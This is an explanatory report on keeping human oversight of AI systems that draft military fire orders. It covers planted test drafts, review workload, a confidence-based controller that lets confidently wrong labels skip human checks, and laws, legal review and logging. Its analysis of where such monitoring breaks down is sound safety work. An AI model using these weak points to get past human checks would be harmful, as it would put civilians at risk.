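Refusing also has to be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal opens a form with six boxes, some tired officers will approve. The unit still needs the reasons for refusals to improve future drafts, but the officer can pick a reason from a short list after the launcher has gone.

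Officers may also hesitate to refuse a draft if refusing could hurt their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its principles for oversight that overriding a system should not hurt anyone's career under a throughput metric. A commander who ranks officers by drafts approved per hour discourages them from pressing "don't fire". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that people who want a human in the loop tend to picture Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false and didn't pass it on. An approval step should not depend on having someone as exceptional as Petrov on every shift.

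### Planting known-wrong drafts

Airports already measure whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Guns and bombs almost never appear in the bags they check, so the software sometimes inserts a picture of one into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that regulators in many countries require this and that airports use the results to identify weak screeners. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. That paper also reports that, in its own experiments, planted targets made people better at finding rare real ones.

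A fires unit could plant drafts with known errors, such as a truck labelled as a launcher, a location inside a no-fire area, or a record two years out of date. The officer would review them along with the rest. This would measure the share of wrong drafts that reviewers miss, which is the number missing from the earlier formula for wrong orders fired.

If 2 percent of 200 drafts contain planted errors, an officer sees four in a shift and spends about ten minutes on them. At that rate, it takes many shifts to estimate one officer's miss rate. An officer who misses two of ten might have a true miss rate from about 6 to 51 percent. With 20 misses in 100, the range narrows to roughly 13 to 29 percent. A unit would have a usable miss rate for its whole staff much sooner than for any one officer.

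Asking officers how careful they are does not show whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects, and many ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. Similarly, an officer approving a fire order could carefully confirm that the grid reference has the right number of digits without noticing that it gives the wrong location.

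Planting faulty fire orders to test officers has dangers that the airport tests don't. An approved test order must never reach the guns, so the mechanism that blocks it has to be separate from the software being tested. An officer who suspects a test may also refuse a real target. During an enemy salvo, the ten minutes spent on planted orders could lead to deaths, so it is better to run the tests during exercises, quiet hours and the review of planned targets. The errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that artifacts in the inserted images could make the airport tests less effective, and a fires officer could similarly learn to recognize planted orders without getting better at spotting real mistakes.

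Some planted errors should be very hard to see on the screen. If nobody catches them, the unit should change the screen rather than retrain the officers. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this sort of test with a checklist, which might confirm that someone told the overseer about over-trust and that a stop button exists. A unit could pass such a checklist and still miss most of its planted errors.

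### Limits on batches and workload

The simplest limit is to disable approval until the officer has opened the file, which prevents an officer from approving fifty drafts with one click. A cap on drafts per reviewer prevents officers from rushing through the files one at a time. At four minutes each, an officer can review 120 drafts in eight hours. A thousand targets a day would then require nine such shifts, which is modest staffing for a large campaign.

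A mandatory wait doesn't ensure that people think about what they are approving. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defense. Five seconds would slow down someone clicking through a list, but it isn't enough time to read a draft. Participants in the used-car experiment had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and they still followed about six in ten of the wrong recommendations.

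When there are too many drafts, somebody has to decide which ones get the most attention. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, studied this with a simulated radar screen. Participants labelled moving objects hostile or non-hostile under time pressure. The software handled some objects itself and referred others to the person, on the assumption that people make more errors as their load grows. For each object, it calculated:

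benefit of referral = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the person decides at that workload

In one illustration, calling a harmless object hostile costs 8 points, missing a hostile one costs 12, and each referral to a person, who is right 90 percent of the time, costs 0.5. If the software estimates a 40 percent chance that an object is hostile, its best guess has an expected cost of 4.8. The person's decision has an expected cost of about 1.5, including the referral, so referring the case saves 3.3 points. At 95 percent, the expected cost is 0.4 for the software and about 1.7 for the person, so the software should decide.

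In tests with people, referring the cases where human review helps most worked significantly better than a policy that ignored the data on each object. Fire orders need a different rule for the remaining cases, because the software must not decide them. The officer can use the ranking to choose which drafts to review in the next four minutes, and any draft the officer doesn't reach lapses. The method also assumes that when the software reports 95 percent confidence, it is right 95 percent of the time.

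### A second approver

For riskier strikes, a second officer could review the draft before anyone fires. Suppose each officer misses 20 percent of wrong drafts. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 4 percent. But both officers read the same screen, so they may miss the same errors. If the second officer misses 80 percent of the errors that got past the first, the pair misses 16 percent, and the second review adds several minutes for little gain.

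If a second officer must also approve a fire order, that officer should decide without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably from different evidence, such as a new image instead of the same file. But in research that Mishra and colleagues review, a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI system whether or not the system was right, and unanimous panels of AI advisers made people rely on AI too much. Two approvals can also leave each officer feeling half responsible. A second approver makes most sense where the expected civilian harm is high and the strike can be delayed.

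### Five procedures from an Australian Army website

The Cove turns several of these ideas into drills that a unit could try at its next exercise:

1. **Spoken confirmation.** The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about its data in one sentence. The commander repeats each item before authorizing the strike. When time is short, the commander signs a checklist of the same four items instead.
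2. **A flag for suspect data.** The unit tags a target if the origin of the training data is unknown, a partner country supplied the data, or someone recently updated the model. The tag doesn't stop the strike, but it changes what the unit must document and review.
3. **A second pair of eyes.** Another authority must approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, or those that come from a partner. The unit sets the longest delay this may cause.
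4. **Five questions for the legal officer.** Does evidence apart from the AI show a lawful target? Is the expected civilian harm proportionate? Where did the data come from, and which flags apply? Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the partner's rules say? With ten more seconds, what would you ask?
5. **An after-action review trigger.** After an AI-recommended strike, the unit records the model, its score, the checks people made and any data flag. Higher headquarters collect these records and use them to revise doctrine.

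The Cove presents the five as examples to provoke discussion and reports no trials of them. Spoken confirmation would probably catch a wrong or newly updated model, because someone has to name the model aloud. It wouldn't catch a wrong label, and saying "point nine four" twice might make the number more persuasive. The data flag takes almost no time, but in a coalition where a partner supplies most of the data, nearly every draft would carry the flag and officers would soon stop noticing it.

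The legal questions are the strongest of the five because the first requires evidence from outside the software. They are also the hardest to fit in, since the legal officer in The Cove's 90-second example has 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. Nobody can assess proportionality in six seconds unless they studied the area beforehand. The last question is still useful because it may bring out a doubt that the other four did not.

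### A controller that sets the amount of checking

Software could decide which drafts need more human attention than others. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, who worked at the US Army War College, propose such software in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They worry that satellites could produce thousands of possible targets within minutes, far more than analysts can inspect, while the enemy keeps firing.

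The controller chooses one of three levels of human involvement, based mainly on the AI model's confidence in the target and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. At the maximum level, a person verifies every stage. At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the model's confidence or the assessed risk to civilians and friendly troops fails a strict threshold. At the minimum level, software handles every stage up to the last. At every level, a person makes the final decision to fire.

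The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method that lets a number belong partly to two categories and so avoids sudden jumps at a cutoff. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". Four combinations therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each combination has a rule worth 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. Suppose the four rules give 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0:

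result = 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate checking.

Suppose it has snowed, and the model was trained on summer images. It labels 100 objects as launchers with a confidence of 95, but only 70 are launchers. Because confidence and the commander's risk tolerance are both high, the controller sets human involvement to the minimum. All 30 wrong labels go through weapon selection and airspace checks and reach the final officer before anyone has looked at them.

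Turning the dial down may not help. If high confidence and low tolerance call for moderate involvement, a person inspects the label only when the confidence score fails the threshold, and a score of 95 passes. No dial setting would then send those 30 objects to an analyst because of their scores. The controller protects against errors the model makes with low confidence, but not against the more dangerous errors it makes with high confidence.

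Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain where weather abruptly changes the landscape. Lowrance and colleagues warn of the same problem. They want analysts to spot-check images for targets the software missed, and designed the controller to accept more inputs.

Errors would be much easier to catch if the controller used the model's measured accuracy under current conditions as well as the model's own score, and sent a random sample of high-confidence targets to an analyst. If 30 of the 100 labels are wrong, a sample of ten has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one wrong label. An analyst who recognizes the error can warn the commander before the other drafts go out.

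The final human decision is a weaker safeguard than Lowrance and colleagues suggest. They treat it as a reason to relax the earlier checks, but the final officer may assume that the earlier stages were sound. They also suggest that the controller could later learn by reinforcement, being rewarded or penalized depending on whether a human had to correct its decisions. An inattentive officer corrects very little, so the controller would learn that less checking works well. They have not yet tested the design, but they list experiments as future work.

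### Judgments to reserve in advance

The controller decides case by case how much a person does. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants allied governments to decide part of this before they fully integrate these systems, by agreeing which judgments must stay human. Summers accepts that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign it, partly by using the same technology.

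The argument relies on a distinction in British doctrine between two advisers. A lawyer deals with "could we strike", meaning whether international law would allow the attack, and a policy adviser deals with "should we?" A lawful strike can still anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, split a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. No fixed rule settles such matters, so Summers considers them poorly suited to automation.

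A drafted fire order makes it easy to skip the question of whether to strike. The software can fill in the target's identity and the collateral damage estimate, and a form with every box completed looks finished. One remedy would be a "should we" field that software can't fill in. The commander could answer it once for the whole day for a launcher in open country, but a policy adviser would have to answer it each time for a compound in a crowded city.

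Even when the rules reserve a judgment for humans, a person can click to approve a strike without exercising that judgment. A unit can test whether reviewers notice a factual error by planting a draft order that labels a truck as a launcher. It is harder to test whether they notice that a strike is lawful but unwise, because experts may disagree about the right answer. It is better for a government to decide in peacetime that certain strikes need a policy adviser than to leave a duty officer to work it out in the middle of the night, although agreements made in advance become outdated as a war changes.

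### What fits into 90 seconds

Many artillery officers would object that every added check leads to more deaths. An essay in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, argues that systems that rely on humans will perform worse as sensors, autonomous weapons and networks speed up the fighting and make decisions more complex. In counterfire, delay gives enemy launchers time to escape. Suppose they drive off at times spread evenly between two and six minutes after detection. Rockets that land after three minutes would catch 75 of 100 launchers. Another 30 seconds of checking would reduce that to 62 or 63, and the other dozen could escape and fire again. If the extra check stops three mistaken strikes, the commander has to weigh those against the dozen launchers.

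The objection applies to checks that delay the shot, but several of the safeguards cause no delay. The table sorts the safeguards for a 90-second window. The times are estimates because nobody has published a trial with officers.

| Safeguard | Time inside the window | Work at other times |
|---|---|---|
| First look without the draft | 10–15 seconds | None |
| Source and age of each field | 5 seconds | Keeping the dates accurate |
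| Other weapons, or holding fire | 5–10 seconds | Working out options for likely firing areas |
| One-click refusal | 1 second | Recording the reason afterward |
| Spoken confirmation | 10–15 seconds | Practice |
| Five legal questions | 30 seconds | Studying the area beforehand |
| Data flag | Almost none | Tracking models and data |
| Planted drafts | None | Exercises and quiet hours |
| Workload limit | None | More reviewers |
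| After-action review | None | After the strike |
| Second approver reading the full file | Does not fit | Approving an area in advance |
| New drone image | Does not fit, unless a drone is already overhead | Watching likely firing areas |

The checks that fit take 61 to 76 seconds in total if one person does them in sequence, which leaves little margin. The legal officer can work while someone else clears the airspace. If the duty officer has only 30 seconds, there is still time for the first look, the date check and the refusal button, but the legal officer's work has to happen beforehand.

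For urgent drafts, a commander could allow quick approval in areas that the staff have studied and recently photographed, and let other drafts lapse unless someone completes the longer checks. The duty officer could then fire within seconds at a launcher in an empty quarry, but not at one beside a warehouse that nobody has looked at recently. Some launchers would escape under this rule, putting friendly troops at risk, so the commander should set the rule openly instead of leaving each officer to guess.

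This time pressure doesn't apply to a clinic, school or other building that has stood in the same place for years. Unless someone is firing from it or an important target is about to leave, the targeting staff can wait four minutes for an image and ten more for a second officer.

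## Rules, testing and outside oversight

A commander who caps the number of drafts per officer, or requires a fresh image of every old target, can drop those safeguards when the pace picks up. They are more likely to last if a higher authority requires them and someone outside the unit checks compliance. Few existing rules require such safeguards and checks for drafted fire orders. Governments wrote most of the rules for weapons, and software that drafts orders doesn't clearly count as one.

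The table lists the main arrangements. The Senate and House entries are versions of the annual US defense bill from the summer of 2026, and neither is law.

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Who checks compliance | Does it reach drafted fire orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Pentagon officials | Mostly not |
| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Yes, on federal agencies | The agencies and the White House | Yes, through general rules on AI |
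| Senate defense bill, section 1647 | If enacted | The Pentagon | Probably, as AI used in targeting |
| House defense bill, section 1524 | If enacted | The Pentagon | Yes, almost by name |
| UK policy on human involvement | Yes, inside the defense ministry | The ministry | Mostly not |
| NATO's AI principles | No | Each member state | Yes, in general terms |
| Article 36 legal review | Yes, on parties to the protocol | Each state, for itself | Disputed |
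| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Nobody | Yes |
| UN weapons talks | Only if states adopt a treaty | Depends on the treaty | Not if a person approves each strike |

### What the standards ask of the approver

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, US officials explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. If the Pentagon applied this standard to AI-drafted fire orders, an officer with 30 seconds to review a strike on a launcher in an empty quarry could probably meet it, but an officer who approved fifty drafts without reading them might also claim to meet it.

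The British defense ministry has similarly required "context-appropriate human involvement" since 2022 in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. A staff that tells the software which types of target to pursue, and where, might therefore satisfy the policy without any approval step. A separate ministry directive from 2024, JSP 936, covers AI across British defense, including software that isn't part of a weapon.

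NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, also apply to AI in general. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A drafting system would fail on traceability if it kept no record of where the values in its drafts came from, and on governability if nobody could switch it off when it malfunctioned. But the allies apply the principles themselves, and NATO can't penalize a member that ignores them.

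Campaigners want a stricter standard called meaningful human control, under which people must have enough understanding, time and authority to determine a use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of research and advocacy on what happens when militaries remove such control. AI-drafted orders illustrate the case for this standard, because a person can formally approve one without enough understanding, time or authority.

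US officials have long objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". They argue that "control" suggests manual operation of the weapon, although a self-guided missile can carry out a commander's intention more faithfully than an unguided bomb. They also consider the phrase too vague to serve as a rule, and worry that it could exclude weapons that would spare civilians.

The point about guided missiles is sound, but it concerns what happens after launch, and the question with a drafted order is what the officer understood beforehand. "Appropriate" is open to the same charge of vagueness as "meaningful human control". Meaningful human control at least leads to things an inspector could check in a fires cell, such as whether the officer had time to open the file and could refuse without being penalized, although it doesn't specify how many seconds are enough.

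The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, a US initiative that more than fifty states have endorsed, is closer to the approver's situation because it covers decision support as well as weapons. It commits states to give each system well-defined uses and to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, partly to reduce automation bias. These commitments are sensible but not legally binding, and endorsing states don't have to show anyone their training records.

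The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organizations want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. Delegates have discussed measures against automation bias, but their working text concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. An officer's approval counts as an intervention, so a treaty based on that text would not cover ordinary AI-drafted fire orders, even those approved by an officer who handles 200 a shift and probably needs protection against automation bias most. The talks also work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

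### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days, and he required a yearly review. The deadline passed on September 3, but no credible public report shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy.

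Trump did not tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which covers AI of every kind. The Pentagon could use that wording to include or exclude drafting software.

A less noticed paragraph of the memorandum may affect drafted orders more. It gave the White House budget office and the committee that oversees national security systems the same 90 days to write a policy, including reporting requirements, on governing AI in those systems, which presumably include Maven. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some rules for drafted orders may never become public.

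The memorandum's section on accountability forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders responsible for respecting those limits and Americans' civil liberties. It doesn't mention accountability for a wrong strike abroad. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that the memorandum creates no dedicated body or reporting duty to enforce even the rules on civil liberties.

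It also limits what a software company can do. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the Pentagon's complaint in the Anthropic dispute, and commanders have good reason to want protection against losing targeting software during a salvo. But if a company discovers that its model is mistaking trucks for launchers, it has to persuade the Pentagon to switch the model off, because it can't do so on its own.

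A Defense Department official told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive contains no such requirement. Small Wars Journal makes a similar mistake when it suggests that the update may retain human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems. If the officials who apply the directive believe it already includes this requirement, they have less reason to add it.

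Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he isn't very worried about the update because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require a human decision by law. Reliability is in the military's interest when a failure means a missed target or a dead soldier. That interest is less certain to protect people near a target, since staffs often skip the damage assessment that would reveal a mistake.

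Doctrine applies to drafted orders more directly than the directive does, because it assigns roles in the targeting cycle. US commanders must follow joint doctrine unless exceptional circumstances justify a departure. The Pentagon reportedly revised its targeting doctrine in 2026. Bloomberg saw internal documents on the revision, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik adds in a Chinese-language report, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said only that the changes followed years of study.

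Russian outlets have an interest in making American plans look reckless, and the wording has been translated at least once, so this report is weak evidence. The reported phrase, "AI initiates under human control", is also ambiguous on the most important point, which is whether a strike needs human approval. It could equally describe a drafted order that lapses if nobody approves it or a strike that goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

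### What Congress may require

The House version of the defense bill comes closest to regulating drafted fire orders. Section 1524 would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover software intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes lawmakers' examples, which include "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Software that labels a launcher, picks two rockets and proposes the strike performs all three tasks.

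Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that many people with different expertise check one another in ordinary planning, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, once the Air Force's chief information officer, also favors congressional oversight but expects that loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves will be hard.

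According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the revised policy would have to cover human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training and human intervention, and sort systems into categories with limits for each. The Pentagon would decide the details, which could range from a review of drafting software as strict as the one for autonomous weapons to an extra hour in a training course.

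The Senate version is more detailed. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This means that they can supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which the system operates. The Pentagon would also have to sort systems into two tiers by risk, test them in realistic conditions, and train people to question and override them.

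Parts of this test fit drafted orders badly. An officer can always "terminate" a draft by ignoring it, so drafting software would pass that part automatically. The requirement to understand the context is much more demanding, and an officer who knows only that a screen shows a launcher with a score of 0.94 may not meet it.

The Senate version also contains a ban, but accounts of its scope differ. NOTUS says it forbids the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, which would cover AI-drafted fire orders. Just Security says it bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without such judgment, and notes that decision support for target development falls outside the prohibitions. Just Security's legal analysis is probably the better guide.

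Several senators had introduced bills of their own beforehand, and some clauses in them would affect an approver more than the general principles do:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. This would help with doubtful labels, but not with a model that is confidently wrong because it has snowed.
- Senator Adam Schiff would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. If a "class" can be a whole night of strikes, the name may reveal little about who examined a particular target.
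- Senator Mark Kelly would have the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.
- Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton would have it study how AI affects the skills and performance of its personnel, which could test the worry that reviewers lose their skills.

None of these bills specifies how much time or information an approver needs, and none addresses the number of strikes. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets in Iran hit by American and Israeli forces over 40 days, a pace Airwars calls "near unprecedented in modern conflict". The US military tends to resist any limit on pace, and a fixed minimum review time in a statute, such as the five seconds ARI proposed, would suit few situations. Lawmakers could instead require the Pentagon to report the number of reviewers and the median time they spent on each file, which wouldn't slow down strikes.

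A separate House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI for the first five years. Missile defense would be exempt. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, on July 17.

In counterfire, the radar that located the launcher might count as a non-AI source. The rule would then cause no delay, but it would also add nothing if the radar fix had started the draft. For a fixed target, an old database entry could also count, since it isn't AI. If reports about the Minab school are correct, the military's own records would have confirmed the mistake, and the strike would have complied with the bill. A better rule would require a source independent of the one behind the draft, whether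 or not AI is involved. That rule could accept a recent drone image analyzed by software but not a copy of the same old record.

Much of the public debate has taken place outside the committees that write these laws. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which has no power to legislate, held the September 16 hearing at which witnesses doubted that human approval is enough. The hearing program, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so none could have said how long reviewers spent on a target in Iran.

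The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced on December 8 that its leaders had released a negotiated text, based on the committee's bill of June 16 and the House bill of July 22. Negotiators can change or drop any provision of either version, and the result becomes law only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it. If section 1524 doesn't become law, the Pentagon can keep treating drafting software as outside the directive.

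### Legal review and model updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish the result.

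It is disputed whether this duty covers software that only recommends. The argument against is that the software harms nobody by itself. Militaries don't send maps or binoculars for legal review, although both help people choose targets. The argument in favor is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and software that picks the target and the munition shapes how a force fights far more than binoculars do.

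The second view is more convincing for software that drafts whole orders, at least where officers approve most drafts unchanged. A lawyer who reviewed only the rocket would find a lawful weapon. The legal risk comes from combining the rocket, the label and the warehouse, which the software does. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* treats legal review as one part of a life cycle that also includes the system's design and how a military integrates it into targeting. It covers decision support as well as autonomous weapons, and warns that claims about precision and legal compliance overstate what happens in practice.

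A review at the time of purchase soon goes out of date, because developers keep retraining the models. Suppose an update teaches a model to recognize launchers in snow. The model now finds 94 of 100 launchers instead of 90, but it mislabels 5 percent of trucks as launchers instead of 2 percent. In an area with 100 launchers and 900 trucks, the number of trucks labelled "launcher" rises from 18 to 45, and the share of "launchers" that are really trucks rises from one in six to about one in three. The developer could still truthfully announce that the updated model finds more launchers.

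A full legal review of every update would take too long if developers retrain a model every week, and it might leave troops with an outdated model that makes more mistakes. A workable rule would require every update to go through the same set of test cases, which the developer has never seen. A lawyer would review the software again only if errors that endanger civilians rose above a set limit, or if the update added a new function, such as choosing munitions or handling a new type of target.

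Two existing texts would support such a rule. The Political Declaration commits states to check that updates haven't degraded critical safety features in systems that keep learning. NSPM-11 bars companies from making material changes without the government's knowledge and approval, so an American official who could ask for the test results already has to approve such updates. Neither text defines how large a change must be to count.

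### Testing the officer and the software together

In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security. The current version is presumably better. But such figures measure only the model's performance, not how well the model and its human reviewer perform together.

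This distinction matters for Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, which would have allowed the secretary of defense to waive its ban on lethal autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. That test is reasonable for a weapon that acts alone, but it could wrongly pass or wrongly reject drafting software.

Suppose a staff working by hand issues 50 fire orders in a shift, and 4 percent of them are wrong. Software drafts 200, and 5 percent of those are wrong, so on its own the software does worse than the staff. If an officer reviews the drafts and catches half of the ten errors without rejecting any correct drafts, 195 orders go out and five of them are wrong, or about 2.6 percent. That error rate is lower than the staff's, but the number of wrong strikes per shift rises from two to five because there are more strikes.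 Testers have to report both the error rate and the number of wrong strikes, along with the 190 correct orders, and leave the commander and the government to decide whether the trade is acceptable.

The Senate version of the defense bill dropped the waiver, which made the ban stricter. The error-rate comparison appears to have gone with it.

Schiff's bill comes closer to a test of the whole arrangement. It would require assessments of how people and machines interact, and trials in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. Testers could find hard cases in past strikes. A separate Just Security article on protected emblems describes an aid worker in Kabul whom a US drone killed in 2021 after he loaded water jugs into his car, and a grandmother and three girls near the Lebanese border who died in 2023 after handling water jugs. The article doesn't attribute these deaths to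 AI. The cases would still be useful in testing because people made those mistakes, so testers can't assume a reviewer would catch the same mistakes in a draft. A test set should also include marked aid vehicles, since Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy in 2024.

The number of cases matters as much as their content. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, they would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. Most of those cases would have to come from exercises, and results from a quiet exercise may not hold on the first night of a war.

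CSET, a research center at Georgetown, has proposed four institutional measures that would turn such tests into limits on use: a defined scope of use for each system, qualified operators, continuous certification, and a responsible-AI officer in each unit. These recommendations are not binding, but they suit AI-drafted orders well because they apply to software whether or not it counts as a weapon.

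For the duty officer's software, a defined scope might be launchers and towed guns in open country, with no more than 120 drafts per reviewer in a shift. The software then shouldn't produce a draft for a building in a town, because that would be out of scope. A scope also gives investigators a definite standard to check against. Its weakness is that a commander under fire will be tempted to widen it, so permission to do so should come from higher up the chain of command and be recorded.

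A military could require officers to catch a minimum share of planted errors on the system their unit uses before they qualify. This test would be more demanding than the proficiency training in the Senate bill, and would show far more about an officer's ability than a certificate of attendance. Under continuous certification, a system's approval would lapse when a model, a data source or the terrain changed, until someone repeated the tests. A military that updates its models every week would need to automate much of this process to keep up.

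The responsible-AI officer could stop a unit from using a model that has started to fail. But if the commander who wants more targets also writes the officer's performance review, the officer will need unusual courage to switch the software off in the middle of a campaign. Having the officer report to a headquarters outside the unit would help, though the commander might then treat the officer as a spy.

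In NSPM-11, the White House gave defense and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication, and parts may remain classified. The government is justified in keeping secret how to fool a model, but it would be harder to justify withholding a summary of whether the tests included the human reviewer.

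### Logs, investigations and reports of civilian harm

*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the US military said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used in 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians and reportedly involved AI. By contrast, in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated under oath that a government version of the company's model Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. He said those workflows helped deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

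The declaration doesn't reveal what Grok did for any of those targets. It may have summarized documents or proposed munitions. But if the software logs its use for each target, an official who can swear that a model contributed to 2,000 strikes should be able to find out whether it contributed to a particular one.

A log should preserve what the officer saw, because databases change. An investigator who opens the clinic's record a month after the strike may find an entry that has been corrected since and wonder how the officer missed it. The log should therefore store the screen as it appeared, the version of each model, the age of each source and any change the officer made. It should also keep the drafts that officers rejected or let lapse, because leaving them out would make the software look more accurate than it is.

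Kelly's bill would preserve targeting records and Gillibrand's would require audits of high-consequence uses, but Just Security finds little in the proposals on exactly what the military must keep. Officers might reasonably object that a complete log will mainly serve to blame them, since an approver can easily become a moral crumple zone. But the log is also such an officer's best defense, because it would show that the screen displayed no warning and that 199 other drafts were waiting.

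The Senate bill would create a repository of incidents in which autonomous weapons or military AI failed. If software correctly copied an outdated record and an officer approved the draft, the strike might never enter the repository, because the software worked as designed. Any credible report of civilian deaths should therefore open an inquiry, and investigators would then establish what part the software played.

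Commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, according to recent reporting cited by Just Security. If that is right, better warnings alone would not have saved the children. An inquiry would need to establish who saw the warnings, what reason they gave for going ahead, and how often commanders had bypassed similar warnings without consequences. So far the military has been investigating itself. An inspector general with access to classified logs would be more independent of the commanders involved.

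Congress requires the Pentagon by law to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine to reduce civilian deaths. The Trump administration has tried to close it but needs Congress to change the law, an unnamed defense official told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Resources for this work have shrunk drastically since early 2025, according to Just Security. The military has therefore cut the staff who would find out what strikes hit while acquiring software that speeds up strikes. Just Security also found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm for AI systems before or after their use.

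Outside groups can supply some of the missing reports, but they can't see the logs. They usually know where and when people died, which is enough to find the strike in well-kept logs. An investigator with access to them could then learn within a day whether the strike began as an AI draft, who approved it, and which drafts still awaiting approval rely on the same source.
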